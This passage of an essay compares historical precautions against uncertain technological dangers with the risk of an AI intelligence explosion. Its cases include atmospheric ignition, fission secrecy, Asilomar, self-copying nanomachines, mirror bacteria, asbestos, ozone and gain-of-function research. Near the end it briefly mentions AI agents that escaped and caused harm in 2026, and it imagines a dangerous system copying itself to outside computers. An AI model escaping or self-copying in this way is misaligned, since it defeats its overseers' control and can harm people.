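Anthropic's threshold is too new to judge by its results, but some older precautions have long records. Scientists tried to guard against atomic bombs, genetically altered bacteria, self-copying machines and mirror-image microbes before anyone had seen the harm they feared. Some of these dangers turned out not to exist, but the atomic bomb proved real. The dangers of self-copying machines and mirror-image microbes remain untested because nobody has built either yet.

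### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few physicists in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether its heat could make the nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion. Each patch of burning air might then heat the next until the fire spread around the world. Another, Hans Bethe, soon found reasons to think this impossible, but Oppenheimer still took the question to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's later remark that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take such a chance.

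The fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy. Hot electrons radiate energy, and most of it escapes because air is transparent to the radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full comparison in report LA-602, which they finished in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists chose the most dangerous plausible value for each unknown. They assumed, for instance, that all the energy from fusion would stay in place to heat the air. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at extremely high temperatures, where losses were still about 1.6 times gains. No bomb of the time could come close to heating a large enough volume of air to those temperatures. To heat a ball of air about 60 metres in radius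 that much, a bomb would have had to split more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, whereas the Hiroshima bomb split less than one kilogram.

Accounts differ on whether the physicists had agreed on a maximum acceptable risk. The well-known story that they had comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. In it, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe denied this, saying that ignition had been shown to be impossible, so there was never a probability to compare with a limit. He called ignition "incredibly impossible" in a 1991 interview, as quoted by the user undefined314 on a physics forum. LA-602 fits Bethe's version better, because it contains energy ratios and no probability.

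A margin of 1.6 on pessimistic assumptions is strong evidence, but it can't support odds as low as three in a million, because the chance that the physicists had overlooked something was surely higher than that. In 1954 designers from the same laboratory expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons, because one form of lithium in the bomb contributed much more than they had assumed. Konopinski and his colleagues admitted that their argument was complicated and had little experimental support, and they wanted more work on it.

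The check was possible because it took only a few people, and because one project controlled whether the first bomb would be built. Compton could in principle have called off the project, but nobody knows whether he would have if the answer had been worse.

### Szilard and the secret of fission

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that if one nuclear reaction released particles that set off two more, the chain reaction could release enormous energy. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. He also proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he expected most people to consider this "premature" until it was too late. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction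 unworkable. They were right about the versions he was then considering, but the danger he worried about turned out to be real.

In January 1939 Szilard learned that neutrons could split uranium. If each split released more than one neutron, a bomb might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that Fermi wanted to play down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought "the conservative thing was to assume that it would happen".

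On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was the only other one testing whether fission releases neutrons. Szilard warned that he might later send a cable about secrecy, but he did not ask for it in the letter. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed that he had dropped the idea, and they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing but agreed to delay their papers. On 31 March their ally Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr went along with it despite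 his doubts.

Joliot replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported similar work. Szilard explained that that work was harmless, but Joliot decided to publish anyway. Weart gives several other reasons for Joliot's decision. Joliot believed in open science, and his team thought bombs were many years away. They also expected somebody to break the pact, in which case they would lose the credit for their discoveries and perhaps the money to develop nuclear power. Joliot told Szilard that he accepted the principle, but that an agreement had to cover every laboratory likely to take up the subject.

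On 22 April French physicists published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

Secrecy worked better a year later. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. George Pegram, a senior colleague, persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption themselves, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit convinced American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee intended to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates.

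Breit's plan protected authors' credit in much the same way as the earlier plan that had failed. The main change was the war, as France was falling to Germany when Breit wrote to the editors. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told him that he would have opposed the plan only six months earlier.

Katja Grace wrote a case study of the episode for MIRI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. These views are compatible, because nobody in 1940 knew how badly the German project would go.

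Szilard wanted secrecy to keep the bomb from Hitler, not to prevent it altogether. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt that such weapons were feasible. Keeping results from a rival is a precaution against the rival developing a technology first, and a country can take it while speeding up its own work.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Biologists in the 1970s agreed to hold back their research, though the evidence of danger was much weaker. Lewis (2009) recounts in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* that by 1972 they could cut almost any DNA molecule into pieces and join pieces from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he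 put off the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The voluntary moratorium was to last only until an international meeting had considered the risks, and researchers seem to have kept to it.

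The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 people came, mostly molecular biologists, along with some lawyers and journalists. They replaced the moratorium with a sliding scale that required stronger containment for experiments judged riskier. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, meaning the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants still opposed the most dangerous experiments, such as those with DNA from highly infectious germs.

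The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the scale into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment:

- P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working habits;
- P2, a laboratory with restricted access and more careful handling;
- P3, a laboratory with lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air flows in and not out;
- P4, an isolated facility like those for the deadliest viruses.

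There were also three levels of biological containment. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required a strain in which no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required further tests to confirm this. Researchers could partly offset weaker containment of one kind, physical or biological, with stronger containment of the other. For DNA from monkeys or people, which seemed the most likely to carry viruses that infect humans, they could use P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

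The weakened bacteria took longer to make than people at Asilomar had hoped. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, needed well over a year to produce a strain that the NIH would accept, so some experiments had to wait even though everybody agreed on the rules.

The NIH started to relax the guidelines within three years. Specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In one test, researchers gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a tumour virus, and the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. By the early 1980s, most experiments required only ordinary precautions.

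The warning was therefore largely a false alarm. Grace, who also studied this case, concludes in MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Asilomar that the specific dangers were "effectively nonexistent". Experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. Grace credits the conference with better laboratory safety practices, and thinks it plausibly prevented regulation and improved scientists' relations with the public. She doesn't say whether avoiding regulation was good for society.

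The burden of the false alarm was modest. Some researchers lost months or a few years, but most could continue their work under containment. They also had reason to fear stricter rules from outside. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard for several months, and the next year Congress considered several bills but passed none.

The organisers kept the agenda narrow, which made agreement easier but left other problems for later. Lewis notes that nobody set up a parallel process for the broader questions behind public attitudes to genetic engineering. Disputes over genetically modified food and embryonic stem cells then had to be handled one at a time, with mixed success. The agenda also left out biological weapons. The Soviet Union was then beginning a large secret programme to make them using genetic engineering, and no voluntary agreement among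 university scientists could have stopped it.

### Self-copying nanomachines

Molecular nanotechnology would build objects atom by atom with tiny machines. K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), warned that machines able to copy themselves from natural materials might spread like pollen and destroy life on Earth within days. This became known as the "grey goo" problem. He proposed that researchers develop the first machines inside tiny sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone opened them. Other people would get only machines with built-in limits on what they could make. In the longer run, he wanted "active shields", defensive machines that would work somewhat like an immune system. (These were the shields that Joy thought would be as dangerous as the things they stopped.)

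Drexler and 11 others met in Monterey, California, in February 1999 to draft rules for researchers, which became Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*. The central rule, which Kurzweil later endorsed, was that nobody should build a machine able to copy itself in a natural environment. The guidelines also suggest ways to build this limit into the machine. The machine could depend on an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, stop working on a set date, or carry its blueprint in encrypted form, so that any copying error would scramble the whole design. Insurers could offer discounts to developers who complied.

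The drafters were encouraged that many privately funded researchers had followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily. They did not endorse a treaty, arguing that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. This argument assumes that a tiny minority could develop the technology without everyone else's research and suppliers. That might be true of the last step, but it is unlikely for a technology that still needed decades of work.

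Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how much warning people would get if the rules failed. If nothing slowed them down, machines that copied themselves every 100 seconds could consume all life on Earth in about two hours. But every machine gives off heat as it builds another, and the Earth can lose heat only so fast. The calculation has three steps:

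1. All living matter weighs about 5 × 10^15 kg. Turning it into machines would release roughly 100 million joules per kilogram, or 5 × 10^23 joules in total, nearly all of it in the final rounds of copying.
2. The Earth absorbs about 1.75 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. At an average surface temperature of T kelvins, it radiates about 2.8 × 10^7 × T^4 watts. Without the machines, the two balance at 281 K, or about 8°C.
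3. To keep the temperature from rising above T, the machines can release only the difference between these two amounts. The last round of copying must therefore take at least this many seconds:

t = 5 × 10^23 / (2.8 × 10^7 × T^4 − 1.75 × 10^17)

| Warming | Heat the machines can release | Shortest time for the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 9.7 × 10^15 watts | about 20 months |
| 19°C | 5.2 × 10^16 watts | nearly 4 months |
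| 39°C | 1.2 × 10^17 watts | 7 weeks |
| 92°C (water boils) | 3.7 × 10^17 watts | 16 days |

Freitas took 4°C as roughly the warming that climate scientists would notice immediately. Machines that stayed near that limit would need about 20 months to consume all living matter. Scientists would notice the heat from faster machines sooner, and early in the process. In the 19°C case, the heat limit starts to slow the machines when they have consumed only about 0.001% of living matter, with about seven months left.

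The conclusion depends heavily on how much heat the machines waste. If they released a thousandth as much, the 20 months would shrink to about 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that could be that efficient, and thought early machines would waste about as much heat as he had assumed.

Freitas's airborne case is more worrying. Machines that used sunlight and carbon dioxide to copy themselves could spread through the air as a fine dust. Existing instruments would detect them only when the dust reached 1% of the amount needed to block out the sun, leaving about 3.5 hours. Detecting the dust at a millionth of that density would add only about 10.5 hours, because the machines multiply so quickly. Freitas proposed clearing the air with nets carried by defensive machines that could not copy themselves. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours, so the nets would have to be ready at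 about a million sites beforehand.

Freitas therefore recommended using satellites to look for unexplained heat, a long-term programme to develop defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life in non-biological hardware, though computer simulations could continue. He and Ralph Merkle later argued in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) that banning all nanotechnology research would make the world more dangerous. They expected such a ban to fail and to slow mainly the responsible groups who would build defences.

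Drexler revised his view of the danger in 2004. He and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology doesn't need machines that copy themselves, because a factory of fixed machines could do the same work more simply and efficiently. A machine taken out of such a factory would be as inert "as a light bulb pulled from its socket", in the words of the October 2004 edition of Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*. Grey goo would then require difficult, deliberate work rather than just an accident. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), he complained that fear of grey goo had drawn attention away from more serious issues, such as strategic competition.

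Nobody has built the kind of machine these rules forbid. The rules have therefore imposed almost no burden, and nobody knows whether people would follow them if breaking them were very profitable.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and drug researchers are interested in them because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a whole cell made of these opposite forms.

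In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Their paper, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, came with a technical report of about 300 pages. Adamala had worked towards making mirror cells herself but had stopped. Immune systems recognise and destroy germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so the scientists expect many immune defences in people, animals and plants to fail against mirror bacteria. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect mirror ones either. If mirror bacteria escaped, nobody could recall them, and they might spread widely and cause fatal infections in many species.

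One objection is that mirror bacteria would starve, because most food in nature has the wrong handedness. The scientists reply that some nutrients, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images, and that a mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium could live mainly on light, carbon dioxide and minerals. Nobody can test the whole argument directly without making the organism, so the evidence comes from experiments with individual mirror molecules and from what biologists know about immunity. It leaves real uncertainty about how well the bacteria would grow.

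The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody make one without strong evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. They did not want to stop research on mirror molecules. Participants at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 discussed how to put this into practice, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on creating mirror life. None of these steps is legally binding.

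Researchers disagree most about where research on mirror life should stop. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that make proteins, and a mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for medicine much more easily than present methods. It would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell. Some scientists would stop before building one, while others think this would give up useful drugs to prevent a distant danger. Stopping earlier leaves more time before a mirror cell could be made if somebody breaks the rule. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had the same difficulty deciding where to set red lines for AI.

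### Where an intelligence explosion fits

Voluntary restraint of this kind is rare. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* covers only six cases, including Szilard's and Asilomar. Such efforts seem more likely when the risk is obvious, the field is small and the government might otherwise step in. Support from respected scientists and from gatekeepers such as journals also helps.

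| Case | Who had to agree | Burden of restraint | Ease of noticing a breach | Whether people could undo the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | One project | Small for the check, very large for stopping | No rival was close enough for this to matter | No |
| Fission research | Physicists in a few countries | Lost credit and funding | Easy, but only after publication | No |
| Recombinant DNA | Many laboratories with a few main funders | Months to a few years of delay | Fairly easy in open research, hard in secret programmes | Perhaps not, if bacteria had spread |
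| Nanomachines | Nobody is close to building them | Almost none so far | Easy if they give off much heat | Only with defences ready |
| Mirror bacteria | A small number of laboratories | Small if mirror molecules stay legal | Fairly easy while the work needs rare skills and materials | Probably not |
| Intelligence explosion | A few leading companies, mainly in the United States and China | Potentially enormous | Hard from outside | Perhaps early on |

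Relatively few actors would need to agree on precautions against an intelligence explosion, but a small number does not guarantee agreement. In 1939, only two teams were doing the decisive experiment, and the plan to withhold results failed because Joliot refused. His reasons resemble Anthropic's for not promising to stop alone. AI also lacks some of the gatekeepers that helped Breit and the NIH, because a company can improve its own models without a journal or a research grant. The nearest equivalents are probably chip suppliers, data centre owners and governments.

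AI differs most from the successful cases in the burden of restraint. Biologists at Asilomar gave up some time, and people who avoid making mirror bacteria give up very little. A leading AI company that stopped could lose most of its business, and its country could lose a military advantage. Part of such a burden can sometimes be removed. Breit protected authors' credit by keeping the original dates on their papers, and Szilard suggested paying young physicists extra for papers they held back. Sharing the benefits of AI between rivals would apply the same idea with far larger sums.

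A software-driven intelligence explosion is also harder to detect. Freitas's machines would be detectable by their heat, which grows with their numbers, but a data centre uses about as much power when it runs AI researchers as when it serves customers, so there might be no such sign.

Whether a step in AI development can be reversed depends on how far its results have spread. A company can shut down a model or go back to an older one while it still controls every copy. It can't take back a better training method once rivals have learned it, just as Joliot's team could not take back its published estimate of the number of neutrons. If a dangerous system copied itself to computers elsewhere, the situation would be more like the escape of a mirror bacterium.

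The NIH could relax its rules safely because researchers could test the feared organisms on a small scale, inside sealed rooms and with weakened bacteria. AI companies can also test models in isolation, but a weaker model's good behaviour is poor evidence about a much stronger successor. No one can yet rule out an intelligence explosion by calculation either, as Konopinski and his colleagues did for the ignition of the atmosphere. Both questions depend on whether a ratio exceeds one. In LA-602, the energy gains stayed below the losses even when every unknown took its most dangerous value, whereas Davidson and Houlden's range for r runs from well below one to well above it.

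## How warnings about other technologies were received

Most of those precautions came before anyone had evidence of harm. In many other well-documented cases, people had some evidence and still waited decades to act.

The best-known collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The agency asked experts to write the histories of 14 hazards, including asbestos, X-rays, overfishing and mad cow disease. They had to say when the first credible scientific warning came, how regulators and others responded, what losses resulted from their action or inaction, and what later decision-makers could learn. The agency chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists understood well enough to judge the response. A second volume, published in 2013, added more well-known hazards and some newer technologies whose harm is still in dispute.

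These examples from the two volumes give an idea of the delays:

| Hazard | Early warning | Action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | Dust rules in 1931, full ban in 1998 | 33 and 100 years |
| Lead in petrol in the US | 1925 | Phase-out from the 1970s | About 50 years |
| Smoking and lung cancer | 1940s | Effective measures by the 1980s | About 40 years |
| Mercury in Minamata Bay, Japan | 1956 | Factory abandoned the polluting process in 1968 | 12 years |
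| CFCs and the ozone layer | 1974 | Montreal Protocol in 1987 | 13 years |

Regulators sometimes moved quickly. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee, who started the project, describes three chemicals that regulators restricted soon after doctors or victims noticed four to seven cases of a very rare cancer or of damaged fertility. He counts only five of the 34 case studies as precaution, meaning that somebody acted before the evidence was strong.

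### A century of warnings about asbestos

Mining of white asbestos began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old patient who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said that ten people had been working in the room when he started, and that he was the only one still alive.

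In 1906, Murray told a government inquiry about a man who had worked in an asbestos factory, but nobody checked the man's story or examined the other workers there. Murray also said that factories were now taking more care over dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930, two British officials published a study of 363 asbestos workers. A quarter of them had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as did two thirds of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Britain introduced rules on asbestos dust the next year, but officials brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969.

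The evidence of harm then became much stronger. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving asbestos workers had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company that had asked for his study tried to suppress it. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year, and it seemed that a few months' exposure could cause it. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998, when asbestos cancers were killing about 3,000 people a year there. A Dutch estimate suggests that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

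Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, so the evidence of harm always came from working conditions that no longer existed. Companies could say that their newer factories were safer, as Murray had in 1906, and nobody could prove them wrong for another generation. Evidence about AI also goes out of date, though much faster. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of mid-July, and the company had newer ones by the time outsiders had assessed the evidence. The delay is worse for AI in one respect, because dust levels were falling, whereas a new model is usually more capable than the one the evaluators examined.

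### Why people waited

Money was the most common reason for ignoring warnings. Marc Le Menestrel and Julian Rode reviewed the cases for the European Environment Agency's second volume and found that companies thought it profitable to continue with the harmful product in virtually all of them. They could do so because most of the harm fell on workers, neighbours and health services. Turner Brothers, a British asbestos company, made almost £9 million in 1965, while its payments to the widows of workers with asbestosis, such as £1 a week, had barely changed since the 1930s.

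Companies also often controlled the evidence. Makers of leaded petrol had a virtual monopoly on research into its effects from 1925 until the 1970s. When an asbestos manufacturer refused to show its records to the American doctor Irving Selikoff, he used a trade union's records instead. Of 392 workers with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis. Anthropic was more open with METR than the manufacturer was with Selikoff, but it kept the right to decide what METR could publish, and outside researchers have no equivalent of the union's records for AI.

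Scientists and officials also contributed to the delays. Scientists wanted strong proof before they would accept that a product caused harm, and officials often took the lack of proof to mean that the product was safe. Specialists in one field missed what those in another already knew. Politicians disliked imposing immediate burdens for benefits that would come after they left office.

Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, who directed the agency in 2001, thought that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. If he was right, better indicators of AI progress won't be enough to make governments act. His judgement calls for some caution, because many of the authors had taken part in the disputes they described. Joe Farman, who wrote the ozone chapter, had discovered the ozone hole, and one of the two authors on asbestos had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma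 cases.

### What a list of disasters leaves out

A collection of known harms can show what happens when people ignore a true warning, but not how often warnings are true. Suppose regulators receive 100 warnings, of which 20 are true, and act promptly on half of the true ones and half of the false ones. A historian who studies only well-known disasters will find the ten true warnings that regulators ignored, and will conclude every time that they should have acted sooner. The historian would reach the same conclusion if there had been 8,000 false warnings instead of 80.

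The same method also makes people look slower to act on warnings than they are. No disaster followed the ten true warnings that regulators heeded, so those warnings are missing from the collection too.

For the first volume of its report in 2001, the European Environment Agency invited industry representatives to suggest precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but found none of their examples strong enough to include. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* searched for such cases more systematically, to test the common objection that the precautionary principle leads to many needless regulations. The principle is a family of rules saying that lack of proof of harm does not excuse inaction against a serious danger.

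They collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. To count as genuine, a case had to meet two conditions:

- Regulators had acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label. A public scare was not enough.
- Later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist.

They looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and then for articles in scientific journals. Their verdicts on the 88 cases were:

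| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Action against one risk would create another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were a label warning that the sweetener saccharin might cause cancer, limits on treating food with radiation, extra planting of American maize to guard against a crop disease that did little damage the next year, and a mass vaccination against swine flu.

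The swine flu case is the most useful for thinking about AI because officials had to choose between preparing and acting. In early 1976 twelve soldiers at an American base fell ill, and one died, from a new flu strain similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. A government adviser suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Other advisers thought that giving it out would then take too long, and in 1957 a flu epidemic had spread faster than the vaccine. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population.

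About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme in December. By then they knew of 107 cases of a rare nerve disorder, six of them fatal, and the disorder was several times more common among vaccinated people. The epidemic never came. Stockpiling would have avoided these injuries, but the advisers would have had to accept a shorter lead time. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew then.

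### How far to trust the count

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier publication of the same analysis. He welcomed the attempt to count false alarms, but argued that the criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, the researchers had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. They might therefore have missed some false alarms.

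The standard for proving a false alarm is also very hard to meet. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had judged only one substance "probably not carcinogenic". A suspicion can stay unresolved if nobody pays to test it. Their 32 unresolved cases include one about nightlights and leukaemia. If regulators had acted in half of these cases and the risks turned out not to exist, false alarms would rise from 4 to 20. The list also leaves out the recombinant DNA rules that followed the Asilomar conference, though those rules were largely a response to a false alarm.

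Four out of 88 is therefore the share of critics' examples that met a strict test, not the rate at which precautions prove unnecessary. The European Environment Agency went too far when it concluded that precautionary actions "certainly do not lead to excessive false alarms". The study still gives that conclusion some support, because critics had every reason to choose their best examples, and many of these turned out to be real dangers.

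### The ozone layer

Ozone loss drew a much faster response than asbestos did. In 1974, before anyone had observed any loss, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light.

The United States restricted CFCs in spray cans in 1977, under a law that required only "a reasonable expectation" of harm. Canada, Norway and Sweden did much the same. In 1980 the European Community froze its capacity to produce the two main CFCs, but most of its factories were running well below capacity, so the freeze had little effect.

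In 1975, Du Pont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), placed a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* promising to stop making them if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. This was an early if-then commitment, but its weakness was that Du Pont itself would decide whether the condition had been met. Until 1986, the company denied that any such evidence existed. AI companies also judge for themselves whether they have crossed their own thresholds.

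In the early 1980s the danger to the ozone layer seemed to be shrinking. Computer models predicted only small losses, and measurements showed no clear trend. When governments signed a convention on it in March 1985, they promised little more than research and the exchange of information. Two months later Farman and his colleagues reported a loss of ozone over Antarctica far greater than any model had predicted. NASA confirmed it in October. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited production of CFCs, on 16 September 1987.

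Measurements helped the warnings about ozone loss because the data were independent of the industry. Scientists had been recording ozone levels since the 1920s, so they knew what was normal, and two groups with different instruments could check the same result. The ozone hole was much harder for Du Pont to dispute than a model's predictions.

The industry's structure also helped, because thirteen groups of companies made about three quarters of the world's CFCs and could also make the replacements. They were content to close their old factories if they had time to profit from the new ones. Farman criticises this bargain in the European Environment Agency's first volume. Some replacements also damaged the ozone layer, though less severely, and governments later had to phase them out too. By the end of 1999, rich countries had spent more than $1 billion paying poorer ones to switch.

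The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, called the Montreal Protocol an act of precaution. Farman thought the negotiators were responding to events that had already happened, and the dates support him. The first version was too weak to guarantee that atmospheric chlorine would ever return to its late-1970s level. Governments tightened it several times, and in 2001 Farman expected chlorine to fall back to that level between 2050 and 2060.

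Even this success would be too slow for a fast intelligence explosion. Governments took 28 months to get from the discovery of the ozone hole to a signed treaty, even though they had been negotiating since 1981. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, danger arrived 20.4 months after the signal. A treaty negotiated at the same speed would come more than seven months too late.

### Making viruses more dangerous

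Scientists have argued since 2011 over experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and no measurement has settled the argument. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Biologists call this gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new ability. Supporters say it shows which wild viruses to watch. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape a laboratory and start a pandemic.

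In January 2012, leading researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments that could make H5N1 flu more transmissible in mammals, which lasted about a year. In October 2014, after several accidents at its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. It lifted this pause in December 2017 and began to review risky proposals one by one. In 2024 it announced broader rules to take effect the following year, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause and a replacement policy.

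The replacement US rules on high-risk pathogen research came in July 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute over them, they forbid federal funding for seven types of experiment, such as those that help a germ spread or evade the immune system. They cover all disease-causing organisms instead of a fixed list. An independent board will review doubtful projects, which the funding agencies used to review themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new federal funding in the life sciences for up to five years.

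Scientists who want stricter control are not satisfied either. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter control, thinks the policy could be both too lenient and too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes the policy is meant to scare people away from research on infectious diseases in general. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

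Funding rules for this research are hard to write because they have to apply before an experiment, when nobody knows exactly what the altered organism will be able to do. A rule that names particular viruses is clear but misses new ones. If the rule instead covers any dangerous result, it includes everything, but researchers can't tell in advance whether they will break it. Changing what a microbe can do is also a standard method in biology, and most such changes are harmless.

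Enforcement also has a large gap. Conditions on federal grants don't bind laboratories that rely on private money, and extending the rules to them would require a new law. The United States can refuse to fund work abroad, but it can't stop another country from paying for the same experiments.

The July policy also forbids funding for mirror life, less than two years after scientists warned against it. Scientists are divided over that ban too.

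### When a warning leads to action

Warnings have usually led to action when people outside the industry could measure the danger. Outsiders can only partly measure AI-driven acceleration. They can follow the public benchmarks, but Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. Their position is closer to that of Selikoff before he found the union records that let him measure asbestos deaths than to that of Farman and NASA, who measured ozone loss themselves.

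Agreement is easier when there are few producers, and frontier AI is about as concentrated as CFC production was. But a concentrated industry can also organise resistance. Asbestos companies formed cartels that slowed the spread of substitutes, some of which had been in use since the 1940s.

Whether a warning is heeded seems to depend on whether producers can profit from the alternative. Du Pont could sell new chemicals to its CFC customers, but an AI company has no comparable product to sell in place of faster progress. It could still earn money from its existing models, and a rule that applied to all its rivals would limit its losses from waiting, but without such a rule waiting is not a profitable alternative.

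Regulators also need to know exactly what they are restricting. Inspectors can test for a CFC because it is a particular molecule. But "automated AI research", like gain-of-function research, covers a wide range of ordinary and dangerous work. Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated AI research twice in the months before declaring it met.

Visible victims have often persuaded people when statistics did not, as when a handful of rare cancers led regulators to act. Faster AI progress has no victims of its own, and many customers welcome it. OpenAI's escaped agents caused harm in 2026, but people can see that as a security failure at one company rather than a sign that progress is speeding up.

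Finally, it helps to have institutions and procedures for making a decision before the decisive evidence arrives. The ozone negotiators already had a convention, a forum and four years of practice when Farman published his results. Governments have no comparable international negotiation on AI-driven acceleration to build on.

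## How much precaution an uncertain danger justifies

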